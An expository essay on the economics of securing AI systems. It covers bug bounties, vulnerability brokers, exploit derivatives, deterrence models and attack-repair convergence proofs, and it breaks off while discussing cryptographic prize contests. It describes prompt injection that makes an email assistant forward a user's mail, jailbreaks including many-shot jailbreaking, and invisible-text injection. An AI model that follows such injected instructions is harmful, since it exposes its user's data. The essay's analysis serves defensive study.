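# Do markets for attacks and defences make AI systems secure?

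## Who pays for attacks, who pays for defence, and what security means

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses one. In a vulnerability market, people pay for knowledge of these flaws. The buyers include the companies that make the systems, criminals who want to rob users, and governments that want to spy on them. Economists and computer scientists have studied this trade since about 2000, mostly for ordinary software. AI developers now also pay to learn of flaws in their own products, which raises the question of whether paid attacking and repairing makes AI systems more secure.

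Suppose an email assistant built on a language model reads a user's incoming mail, drafts replies and can send them. A student discovers that a certain paragraph, pasted into an ordinary message, makes the assistant forward the user's last hundred emails to the sender. The paragraph is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows against its user's interest. The flaw is also a zero-day, a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about. The maker would pay for the paragraph to block it, perhaps through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A criminal would pay because mailboxes hold invoices and password-reset links, and an intelligence service would pay if a foreign minister's staff use the assistant, but neither has a reason to repair the flaw.

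A government that buys a flaw often has reasons not to warn the maker, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined the head of an American agency whose staff have found an exploit for Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency use it against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successes, and its superiors will probably never learn of foreign successes against American targets. Smaller countries have an even stronger motive to keep quiet, since they have fewer citizens to defend and more foreigners to attack. The risk of keeping quiet depends partly on the rediscovery rate, the chance that another party independently finds the same vulnerability within a given time.

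### What there is to protect

Attackers can target a model's refusals as well as agents such as the email assistant. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its maker trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one method that works across many forbidden requests. A system's attack surface is the set of all inputs or actions through which someone could attack it. For a model's refusals, this includes anything a user can type. For an agent, it also includes anything a stranger can put in front of the model, on a web page or in a shared document. Both are surrounded by ordinary software, such as login pages, file stores and code libraries, which has ordinary bugs.

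Different attacks harm different people. A jailbreaker is usually the customer, and any victim is someone who never dealt with the AI company. In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim. A break-in through the ordinary software may hurt both customers and the company. How far the economic arguments below apply to each target depends on who bears the loss.

### Why sellers spend too little on security

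Some of the best-known evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, banks in those countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. A comparison of a few countries cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that security depends on more than the size of the budget. Anderson's explanation is that we should expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails.

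Economists call the misplaced loss an externality, a side effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. Anderson borrowed a second example from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer users might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Jailbreaks resemble the $1 case because a customer gains little from a model that resists other customers' misuse, and may even find the refusals a nuisance.

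Firms' rush to release products makes this worse. In markets where users attract more users and switching is difficult, the first firm to win a large following tends to keep it. Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational to ship early and fix security in a later version.

Even a buyer who bears the loss has to be able to recognise a secure product. The economist George Akerlof took used cars as his example of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. In Anderson's version there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. The problem may be worse for security software because often even the vendor does not know how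 secure its software is, as Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics*.

An AI company might respond by publishing an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts under stated rules. But the figure depends heavily on who attacked and how. A low rate against old jailbreaks is weak evidence about adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the particular defence. Outside evaluation is the other obvious remedy. Under the American government's older "Orange Book" scheme, the party relying on the evaluation carried it out. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory, and so had a motive to look for the easiest examiner. Anderson found the newer approach unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

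Stuart Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, thought the main difficulty was that customers had no way to compare the security of products, rather than externalities. Firewalls sold well, he noted, so customers will pay for security when they understand the benefit. If he is right, a good measure of security would do much to fix the market. That seems plausible for prompt injection, where a buyer choosing between two assistants is choosing how exposed to be. It is much less plausible for jailbreaks, because even with a perfect measure, the buyer would only learn about a harm that falls on somebody else.

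Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, observed that people tend to shirk when others share the benefit of their effort. When many parties contribute to one defence, the damage depends on how their efforts combine. Reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's effort, on the smallest effort (the weakest link), or on the largest (the best shot). Anderson and Moore find all three in software. Testing adds up across testers, one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, and a single good architect can protect a whole design. Where efforts add up, those with most to gain relative to their costs do the work and the rest free-ride. Where the smallest effort counts, the party with least to gain sets the level for everyone, and each extra participant makes the system less reliable.

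An agent with many connected tools looks like a weakest-link system. Suppose it reads from fifty sources, each with an independent 99% chance of carrying no successful injection. The chance that all fifty are clean is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The operator of any single source has little reason to pay to secure the other forty-nine.

### Four kinds of market

Rainer Böhme, a researcher in the economics of security, compared four market arrangements that might supply the missing incentives or information: bug challenges, brokers, exploit derivatives and insurance. In *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 lecture abstract from the Chaos Computer Club, he described the existing trade in vulnerabilities as "neither structured nor liquid".

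Bug challenges include bounties. In a bounty, the system's owner sets a price, outsiders send reports, and the owner's staff do the triage, which means deciding which reports are real and serious. A bounty differs from ordinary red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its failures, because the owner usually pays for results rather than hours. The owner therefore doesn't pay for failed searches, but also doesn't learn how many there were.

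Brokers pass information about vulnerabilities from the people who find them to others who might want it. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) contrasted CERT, a public emergency-response body that relied on volunteers and issued advisories to all users, with firms such as iDefense, which paid finders. Anderson and Moore describe how the paying brokers made money by telling the affected vendor and their own subscribers at the same time, so that subscribers could adjust their firewalls before anyone else. A subscription is worth more when non-subscribers are harmed, so a broker could gain by leaking the information it had bought.

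Exploit derivatives are financial contracts that pay out depending on whether someone finds a flaw in a program. In Böhme's scheme, as Anderson and Moore summarise it, an issuer sells them in pairs. One contract pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a vulnerability in a given program by a given date, and the other pays the same sum if somebody does. If the sum is $100, the pair is worth $100, because exactly one of them will pay. If the second contract trades at $30, the first should therefore trade at about $70, which implies that traders put the chance of a discovery near 30% (ignoring interest and any premium for risk). A company that depends on the program can buy the second contract as a hedge. A researcher who has searched hard and found nothing can buy the first, so this is the only one of the four arrangements that directly rewards an outsider for evidence of security. The market needs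 many traders and an agreed rule on what counts as a vulnerability. The idea was slow to catch on, and in 2016 the security blogger sirdarckcat was still trying to persuade readers that such a market was feasible.

A firm that buys insurance pays a premium to an insurer, which then has a reason to inspect the firm's defences and to learn, over years, which of them work. Anderson and Moore blame the weakness of this market partly on correlated risk. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, should expect about ten claims. If the breaches are independent, it will rarely see many more than that. If the only danger is a flaw in a program that all the clients use, the expected number is still ten, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. An insurer would have much the same problem with businesses that all build on one company's language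 model.

### Three meanings of "secure"

What these markets could achieve depends on what "secure" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. In the strictest sense, a system is secure when it has no vulnerabilities left. Large programs fall far short of this. Anderson's illustrative figure for Windows 2000 was a million bugs, of which perhaps 1%, or 10,000, were critical to security. For a language model, it is hard even to say what a complete list of vulnerabilities would contain.

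A system may instead count as secure when its defences exceed the deterrence threshold, the level above which an attack costs the attacker more than it is expected to earn. Schechter's example is a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 and that guards $100. A thief who wants money will leave it alone, even if it has flaws. He added in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. If one exploit costs C and yields a net gain v from each of n victims, the profit is n × v − C. At $100 a victim, a $1,000 exploit breaks even on the tenth. An exploit for an assistant with a million users would recover $10,000 by earning one cent from each. The threshold is also useless against attackers who want something other than money, such as a government seeking a minister's mail.

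The third meaning is that harm stays limited when an attack succeeds. For example, the email assistant might be unable to write to a new address until the user clicks to approve. The student's paragraph would still fool the model, so the system would fail the strictest test, but the assistant could not send the stolen mail to a new address unless the user approved the message. Such limits lower v, so they can also make an attack unprofitable even if nobody fixes the underlying flaw.

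### Measuring security by the price of a break

Schechter's proposal uses the second meaning of security. He defined the cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system. Buying an attack from someone else also counts, so in practice the cost to break is the least anyone must spend to get a working attack. Cryptographers already thought about the cost of breaking a cipher this way. Schechter wanted to apply the same reasoning to whole products and use a market to measure the cost.

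The price of an exploit puts an upper bound on the cost to break a product. If a tester sells a working exploit for $4,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $4,000. The blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) relays a report that Russian hackers sold an exploit for a Windows image-file flaw for that amount. To establish a lower bound, a firm can offer a reward for every new vulnerability in its own product and repair each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that a break costs at least the reward.

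Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, describes a hypothetical company that offers $100 for a security flaw in its product before release. The offer rises by $1 an hour until someone claims it, then resets to $100. (Ozment's text has $1 a day, but his sums fit the hourly rate.) After fourteen days without a claim, the reward is 100 + 24 × 14 = $436. The company releases the product with a guaranteed minimum reward of $250 and pays for four more flaws. Thirty-two days then pass without a claim, which raises the offer to $1,018. A rival boasts that nobody has reported any flaws in its product, so the company pays an intermediary to offer $100 for one and soon gets it. The company's product now costs at least $250 to break and the rival's at most $100, so the company's product is safer despite having more known flaws. An unattractive part of this tactic is that the intermediary keeps the flaw from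 the rival, whose customers remain exposed.

The two bounds are not equally good. The upper bound rests on a sale that took place. The lower bound rests on silence, and it needs an additional premise:

1. The firm offers a reward R for any new vulnerability.
2. Anyone who could find one for less than R would look for it and report it.
3. Nobody reports one.
4. Therefore nobody can find one for less than R.

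Schechter asserts the second premise more or less outright, but it is doubtful. Skilled people may not have heard of the offer, or may have better-paid work. They may also fear that someone else will report the same flaw first. If a search costs $5,000 and there is an even chance of that, the reward has to exceed $10,000 before the search is worth starting. An attacker who only wants to use the flaw doesn't need to be first, so a $10,000 reward can go unclaimed on a system that costs $5,000 to break. Ozment concedes that the unclaimed sum only approximates the true cost, because it also reflects risk and transaction costs.

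The main weakness of an unclaimed prize as evidence of security is that the producer does not know how many people have tried to claim it, and the public sees the same unclaimed prize however many have tried. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product contains a flaw, and a competent searcher would have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If nobody searches, the chance that the flaw exists remains 50%. If one such person searches and fails, it drops to 41%, and if ten search independently and all fail, it drops to about 3%.

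A larger reward should attract more searchers, but it is expensive to maintain. A firm that advertises a constant reward of $20,000 must pay that amount for each unique flaw, and Ozment notes that many reports often arrive just after release, when customers start using the product in settings the testers never tried. He also admits that, for a widely used product, the information at stake across all customers will almost certainly be worth more than any reward. He responds that thieves find it hard to turn access into money, and that the reward is mainly useful for comparing products. But a lack of reports is still hard to interpret in such a comparison, because a famous product with a $250 reward may have had a thousand searchers while an obscure one with the same reward had none.

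As a partial remedy, Ozment proposes that testers register with a trusted third party in return for a lower fee when they submit a report. The third party would then know how many testers had registered, but not how skilled they were or how many hours they had spent. He would keep the exact number secret, because testers who knew they were few could agree to hold back their reports until the reward rose. Secrecy protects the firm's budget, but customers still cannot tell whether the reward went unclaimed after a thousand attempts or after none.

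## When repeated attack and repair should converge

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that under certain conditions a system's flaws eventually run out if testers keep searching for them and the owner repairs every one they find. They also calculate how much defence it takes to make an attacker stop trying. A computer has checked their main convergence proofs, so any doubts about those proofs concern the assumptions.

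### A fixed list of attacks

Suppose that N attacks work against a system at the start and that no new ones ever become possible. An attack may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools around it. Testers attack the system in rounds, and Majumdar and Chavan assume three things:

1. While an attack remains open, testers have at least a chance ε of finding it in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
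2. The owner repairs every attack that testers find before the next round starts.
3. Later changes to the system never reopen a repaired attack.

Any one attack then survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε, and survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

P(not finished by round t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

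The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the owner will eventually close every attack with probability 1. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance per round of finding each open one, the bound falls below 5% after about 990 rounds.

Ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds if ε stayed at 1%, but it would probably fall. At a 1% chance for each attack, testers find an average of ten in the first round when 1,000 are open, and would have to find 100 when 10,000 are open. If testers can check only one of the 1,000 attacks per round, chosen at random, ε is 1/1,000 and the same 95% assurance takes about 9,900 rounds.

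For a language model, the list is finite but far too long to check one prompt at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten fragments. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if testers need to check far fewer cases, or if each repair blocks many attacks at once.

### A list that grows

The number of possible attacks also grows as developers give models more to read and more tools to use. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a very long prompt with examples that steer the model towards forbidden behaviour. This attack became possible when models could accept prompts of that length, and developers would never have found it by testing short prompts.

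Majumdar and Chavan prove that the owner still closes each particular attack eventually, as long as testers have some fixed chance of finding it once it becomes possible. But there may never be a time when every attack is closed. In their simplest example, the attacks form an endless list and the defence in round t blocks the first t of them. Attack 500 fails from round 500 onwards, and every other attack is blocked in its turn. But in any round an attacker can still succeed with a single attack from later in the list, such as attack 501 in round 500.

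The same example shows how their result fits with Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every attack. Every version of the defence is vulnerable to some attack, but the vulnerability changes from one version to the next.

The number of attacks open at any time depends on how fast new ones appear. Suppose product updates make ten new attacks possible each round, and testers still have a 1% chance of finding each open attack in a round. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average. Even if the owner repairs every attack that testers find, the number of open attacks settles near 1,000, because at that level testers find about ten per round, as many as the updates add.

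Testers may also lose interest as finds become rare. Suppose an undiscovered attack has a 1/t chance of being found in round t, starting from the second round. The chance that it has survived round t is then also 1/t, which goes to zero, so somebody will eventually find it. If the chance of discovery falls faster, as 1/t², the attack has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Majumdar and Chavan show that eventual repair is certain if the chances of discovery in successive rounds add up to infinity. A bounty that stays open for years does not guarantee this, because people may search less and less as easy finds run out.

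Using several kinds of testing can help find attacks that one kind misses. If 90% of rounds use an automated scanner that can never find a certain attack, and 10% use human testers who find it one time in twenty, the overall chance of finding it is 0.5% per round. The owner can also discover attacks from reports of real incidents, but only after someone has been harmed.

### Repairs that close a whole family

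Several attacks may exploit the same weakness. If an assistant obeys instructions written in invisible text on web pages, stripping out invisible text stops every attack that relies on it, however the instructions are worded. Majumdar and Chavan call such a group, or family, of attacks a patch region.

To see how much families help, return to testers who check one attack per round, chosen at random from 1,000. When k attacks remain open, the chance of picking one of them is k/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/k rounds. Adding up the waits gives

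1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds.

Finding the last attack alone takes 1,000 rounds on average. If the 1,000 attacks instead form 20 families of 50, and finding any member lets the owner close its whole family, the same sum has only 20 terms. The expected time is then 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 72 rounds, roughly a hundredth of the time needed when each attack must be found separately.

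Treating all families as equally easy to find is a simplification. If testers come across one of the twenty only once in 1,000 rounds, finding it takes 1,000 rounds on average, however quickly the owner closes the other nineteen. The time needed therefore depends on the number of families and how easily testers find the rarest one.

The result also holds if repairs sometimes fail, as long as a failed repair doesn't undo earlier ones. If testers find a family with probability at least 1% per round, and a repair then works with probability at least one half, the chance of finding and repairing the family in a given round is at least 0.5%, and the waiting time roughly doubles.

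This is the best reason to hope that attack and repair could converge for language models, whose individual attacks are too many to count, but it is also the part with the least evidence. Blocking a malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, in which case the "family" contains only that prompt. Majumdar and Chavan do not measure how many families a real model has, or how often a repair closes a whole family.

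### When an attacker gives up

A system with open attacks may still be safe from anyone who wants to make money. Majumdar and Chavan derive a formula for the deterrence threshold, the point at which such an attacker gives up. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. Here the defender commits first. There is one flaw, and the two sides race to find it:

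- a is the amount of effort the attacker commits.
- r is the rate at which one unit of effort finds a working exploit.
- c_A is the cost of one unit of effort, which the attacker pays in advance.
- v is what the attacker earns per day while the exploit works.
- m is the rate at which the defender finds and closes the flaw before anyone uses it.
- μ is the rate at which the defender ends a compromise after it has begun.

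A rate of 0.1 per day means an average wait of ten days. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m) and then keeps access for 1/μ days on average. The expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A a.

The first small amount of effort is the most productive. Each unit of it adds about r/m to the chance of winning, so it earns vr/(mμ) and costs c_A. If even this effort does not pay, none will. The attacker therefore gives up when

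mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

When mμ is below θ, the attacker chooses the most profitable effort, and the chance of compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

For example, suppose an exploit for an email assistant earns a criminal $1,000 a day. One unit of effort is hiring a researcher, who costs $5,000 and, working alone, would take 20 days on average to find the flaw, so r is 0.05 per day. Then θ is 1,000 × 0.05/5,000, or 0.01. If a company takes ten days on average to find and close the flaw, and ten days on average to end a compromise, then m and μ are both 0.1 and mμ is 0.01, just enough to deter the criminal. If each takes a little over eleven days instead, m and μ are both 0.09, mμ/θ is 0.81, and the chance of compromise is 1 − √0.81, or 10%.

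Now let the cost of an attack fall tenfold, perhaps because an AI system does most of the researcher's work. θ rises tenfold, and the result depends on how the company responds:

| Situation | Days to find and close the flaw | Days to end a compromise | Chance of compromise | Expected days of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in cost | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Attack costs a tenth as much | 11.1 | 11.1 | 72% | 7.9 |
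| Company also finds and closes flaws ten times faster | 1.1 | 11.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Company instead ends compromises ten times faster | 11.1 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.1 |

If the defence stands still, the criminal pays less per researcher but spends more in total, about $2,260 instead of $1,000. If the company matches the fall in cost, the original 10% returns. But AI tools available to both sides need not cancel out, because m is the rate of finding *and closing* flaws, and cheaper searching speeds up only the finding. If the eleven days consist of one day of searching and ten of writing, testing and releasing the repair, searching ten times faster shortens the total only to about ten days. The chance of compromise then falls from 72% to roughly 70%. A bounty has the same limitation, because it pays outside researchers to find the bug before criminals do, but the owner still has to fix it.

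Quick repair after a compromise deters attackers only if they earn money for each day the compromise lasts. A thief who copies a mailbox in a minute has little further use for the access. If success is worth a single sum B, the term for the length of the compromise drops out, and the attacker gives up only when m ≥ Br/c_A, however soon the compromise ends. The same is true of a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions, since the company cannot take them back.

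### When a defender prefers to stay exposed

A company that could deter an attacker may still find it too expensive. Let L be the company's loss per day of compromise and κ the cost of raising m by one unit. If the speed of ending a compromise is fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that a company whose existing defences fall short should pay for full deterrence only if

κ ≤ Lc_A/(2vr).

The right-hand side also equals L/(2θ), the value of the last bit of defence before the attacker gives up. Cheaper attacks therefore raise the level of defence the company needs for deterrence and lower the highest price at which deterrence is worth buying.

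Suppose the email company loses $2,000 a day during a compromise, and raising m by 0.01 costs $600, so κ is $60,000. Before the fall in attack costs, the limit on κ is $100,000. Full deterrence costs about $1,270 and removes an expected loss of about $2,220, so the company buys it. After the fall, the limit is $10,000. Full deterrence would cost about $61,000 and remove an expected loss of about $15,900. Even a small improvement isn't worth buying, because raising m by the first 0.01 costs $600 and saves about $350. The company's best choice is to do nothing and accept a 72% chance of compromise.

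But L includes only the company's own loss. If its users and their correspondents lose another $18,000 a day, the total loss is $20,000 a day, and the combined limit is again $100,000. Deterrence would then be worth the $61,000 it costs, but the company would still have no reason to pay for it. The gap between the company's loss and the total may be much wider for jailbreaks, because their victims are mostly outsiders.

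The choice is less stark when the company can also pay to end compromises sooner. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, attacks are so cheap that deterring them isn't worth the expense. A defender who can invest only in finding flaws spends an average of 0.79 units of time compromised. If the defender can also invest in repair, that falls to 0.30, and total cost, including expected losses, falls from 6.57 to 4.10. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real attacks, but they suggest that limiting the damage can be a sensible aim when stopping attacks is too expensive. In *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) model a related choice that banks face between protection and resilience.

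### How much other models would spend

Most economic work on security budgets starts from a simpler model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In this model, no attacker responds to the firm's defences. The firm knows the chance of a breach and the loss it would cause, and each extra dollar of spending lowers that chance by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss.

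Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of breach function, the best security budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In a simple case, let X be the expected loss before any spending, and suppose that z dollars reduce it to Xe^(−qz), so that every further dollar removes the same fraction of what remains. The total cost is z + Xe^(−qz), which is lowest at z = ln(qX)/q. Dividing by X gives the budget as a share of the expected loss, ln(qX)/(qX), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when qX = e. A firm with an expected loss of $1 million should therefore spend at most about $370,000.

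*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, notes that later mathematicians extended the 37% rule to many other breach functions, and others found exceptions. It adds that the best budget does not always rise with vulnerability, because it may be better to protect a moderately exposed system and neglect a badly exposed one.

The model can also include harm to outsiders. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues showed in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) that counting these losses raises the best budget by at most 37% of the expected external loss. If the firm's own expected loss is $1 million and other people's is $9 million, the ceiling on the budget rises from about $370,000 to $3.7 million. The US Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such external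 losses may make it rational for private firms to underinvest.

A ceiling of 37% looks much less safe once attackers can respond. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) model an attacker who can try repeatedly. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success earns G. The attacker stops when s is no more than 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G when G is much larger than c. If a success earns ten times the cost of an attempt, the defender has to reduce s below about 9.5% to deter the attacker. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of doing so the price of deterrence.

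In one of their examples, each attempt costs the attacker 1 and succeeds 75% of the time if the defender spends nothing. A breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10. If the defender spends z, the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.75/(1 + z). As spending rises from zero to about 2.2, the attacker compensates by making more attempts. Beyond that the attacker makes fewer, and at 6.9 stops altogether. A defender who applied Gordon and Loeb's formula to the 75% figure would spend only 1.7, and its total cost, including the expected loss, would be 8.6. Deterring the attacker completely would cost 6.9 in total, and doing nothing would cost 9.3.

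Ebel and Mitra find that the best choice is always one of three, which they label "all in", "some" and "none", and that a small change in the system can switch it from one to another. In another of their examples, where the potential loss is $100,000, their formulas imply that the best budget rises to about $94,000 as the initial chance of success per attempt approaches 80%, and then drops to zero. At that point, deterrence and doing nothing cost about the same, and spending half the price of deterrence would leave the defender about $22,000 worse off than either.

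Majumdar and Chavan's defender never faces such a cliff, because in their model the best level of defence changes gradually as costs change. The models differ because each pair of researchers assumed different shapes for the race and the breach function, and neither pair fitted those shapes to data. Both models support the view that a rule that ignores the attacker's response can recommend far too little defence.

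### Many channels and shared warnings

A company usually has to defend several channels at once, such as email, web pages, shared files and connected tools. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies how this affects a contest in which attackers and defenders both invest in AI. The "discount" is the defensive value lost as attackers adapt. When a company relies heavily on a detector, attackers gain more from learning to evade it, so the company's own spending gives them a reason to invest.

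Bono compares how much an extra unit of attack raises the risk of a breach with how much an extra unit of defence lowers it. When neither side has yet invested, and a fixed security staff must divide its attention among n channels, the ratio is

R = R₁ × n/(1 + γ(n − 1)).

R₁ is the ratio for a single channel, and γ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning in one channel helps detection in the others. Defence has the advantage when R, the ratio across all channels, is below 1. If R₁ is 0.5 and there are 50 channels, R is 25 with no shared warnings, 0.98 when γ is 0.5, and 0.5 with full sharing. Bono's main result is that with full sharing, R does not depend on the number of channels.

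Bono calls the attacker's advantage from extra channels "completely neutralized", which is true of the ratio but not of the total risk. The company gets as much from each unit of defence as it would with one channel, but it still has 50 places where its defences can fail, like the agent that reads from 50 sources. Bono also leaves out the cost of connecting the warnings. If monitoring is mostly automatic and costs little to extend, staff attention no longer limits defence and sharing matters less.

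Shared warnings between companies raise the free-riding problem that Varian described, because each company would rather receive them than supply them. Stronger private defences may also push criminals towards a rival, so a company can spend more on its own protection than is good for companies as a group. Bono therefore expects too much private defence and too little sharing. He argues for this by analogy rather than from a model with many defenders, but it still complicates the claim that a company which ignores outsiders' losses will always spend too little. For example, a user who gives up on jailbreaking one language model may try another, in which case the first company's success has prevented no harm.

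### Repairs that come undone

The convergence theorems depend heavily on the assumption that repairs last, but there is good reason to doubt that repairs to language models do. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A developer who fine-tunes a model to improve its coding may unintentionally make an old jailbreak work again.

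They leave the effect of imperfect retention to future work, but a simple calculation shows how sensitive the result is to it. Take 1,000 attacks again, and suppose that in each round testers have a 1% chance of finding each open attack and each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening. In the long run, attacks reopen as fast as testers find them, which happens when 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, are open. Even if the owner keeps testing forever, about 91 attacks remain open on average. If the chance of reopening is only one in 10,000, about ten remain open. To bring the average below one, the chance has to be about one in 100,000, roughly a thousand times smaller than the chance of discovery.

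Losses may also come all at once. Suppose the developer replaces the model every 500 rounds and each new model starts with all 1,000 attacks open. On average, about seven attacks are still open just before each replacement. In practice, some repairs would probably survive a replacement, especially those outside the model, such as a rule that the assistant must ask before writing to a new address.

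Majumdar and Chavan propose that developers keep a growing collection of known attacks and a separate set of harmless requests. Every new version of an input filter has to block all the attacks and allow all the harmless requests, so a filter can't pass by blocking everything. They built a small version of this check using garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. The check makes it harder for a developer to undo an old repair without noticing, but it covers only the attacks in the collection, and a filter could pass by matching only their exact wording.

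Testing a repair is harder when the same prompt can produce different answers. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail a single retest 95% of the time, even if the repair did nothing. The developer would need to see the attack fail 59 times in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%. Under Majumdar and Chavan's definition, an attack on such a system can count as closed when its chance of success is below a threshold chosen in advance. But if that threshold is 1%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts could still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

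## Cryptographic challenges and design competitions

Cryptographers have invited strangers to attack their work since the 1970s, through challenges and design competitions. In a challenge, someone publishes a fixed target, such as an encrypted message, and pays whoever breaks it. In a design competition, many teams submit methods for the same job and attack each other's entries, and a standards body adopts one or more of the entries that withstand the attacks. Design competitions have a much better record of producing security than challenges do.

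### Prizes for breaking a fixed target

RSA, an encryption method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Each user publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read that user's messages. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message that RSA's inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit number, and offered $100 for the solution. Gardner wrote that nobody would ever factor numbers of that length, as the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in *Essays* (1998). About 600 volunteers factored the number in April 1994, using some 1,600 machines. They had faster computers and a factoring method invented after Gardner's column.

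RSA Laboratories opened a longer contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, in March 1991. It published a list of numbers of increasing size, and researchers factored the smallest, with 100 digits, within two weeks. In August 1999 researchers factored one of 155 digits, or 512 bits, a key length that American export rules had made common in online shopping. In 2001 the company published a new list, with prizes ranging from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2,048-bit number. It had paid only the 576-bit and 640-bit prizes when it closed the contest in 2007.

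Another series of challenges concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's cipher since 1977. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. Everyone agreed that an attacker could try them all but disagreed about the cost. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1997 RSA's parent company began offering prizes for finding one. Volunteers took 96 days that year and 39 days in early 1998. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, took 56 hours with Deep Crack, a machine it had built for $250,000.

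| Target | Prize | Offered | Broken | Work in the successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | $100 | August 1977 | April 1994 | About six months on 1,600 machines |
| DES, first challenge | $10,000 | January 1997 | June 1997 | 96 days on volunteers' computers |
| DES, challenge II-2 | $10,000 | July 1998 | July 1998 | 56 hours on Deep Crack |
| DES, challenge III | $10,000 | January 1999 | January 1999 | 22 hours on Deep Crack and volunteers' computers |
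| RSA-640 (193 digits) | $20,000 | 2001 | November 2005 | Five months on 80 processors |
| SHA-1 collision | About 2.5 bitcoin | September 2013 | February 2017 | 6,500 processor-years, plus 110 years on graphics processors |

Cryptographers learned little from the DES results, but the results ended the argument about how much it would cost to break the cipher. Later in 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) restricted single DES to old systems and told everyone else to use Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times.

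The last prize in the table, for a collision in the hash function SHA-1, needed no judge. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and a collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, locked up money on the Bitcoin network with a short program that would release it to anyone who supplied a collision. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, published one in February 2017, and somebody used their files to collect the bounty the same day. It was worth about $3,000, while the computation would have cost over $100,000 even at the cheapest rates for rented processors. The prize had gone unclaimed for more than three years, although cryptographers had regarded SHA-1 as broken since 2005, when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a theoretical attack. Browser makers were already withdrawing SHA-1 by 2017, and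 the published collision left no excuse for further delay.

### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Companies have often used an unclaimed prize to advertise a product's strength. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) gave three reasons why such contests prove little.

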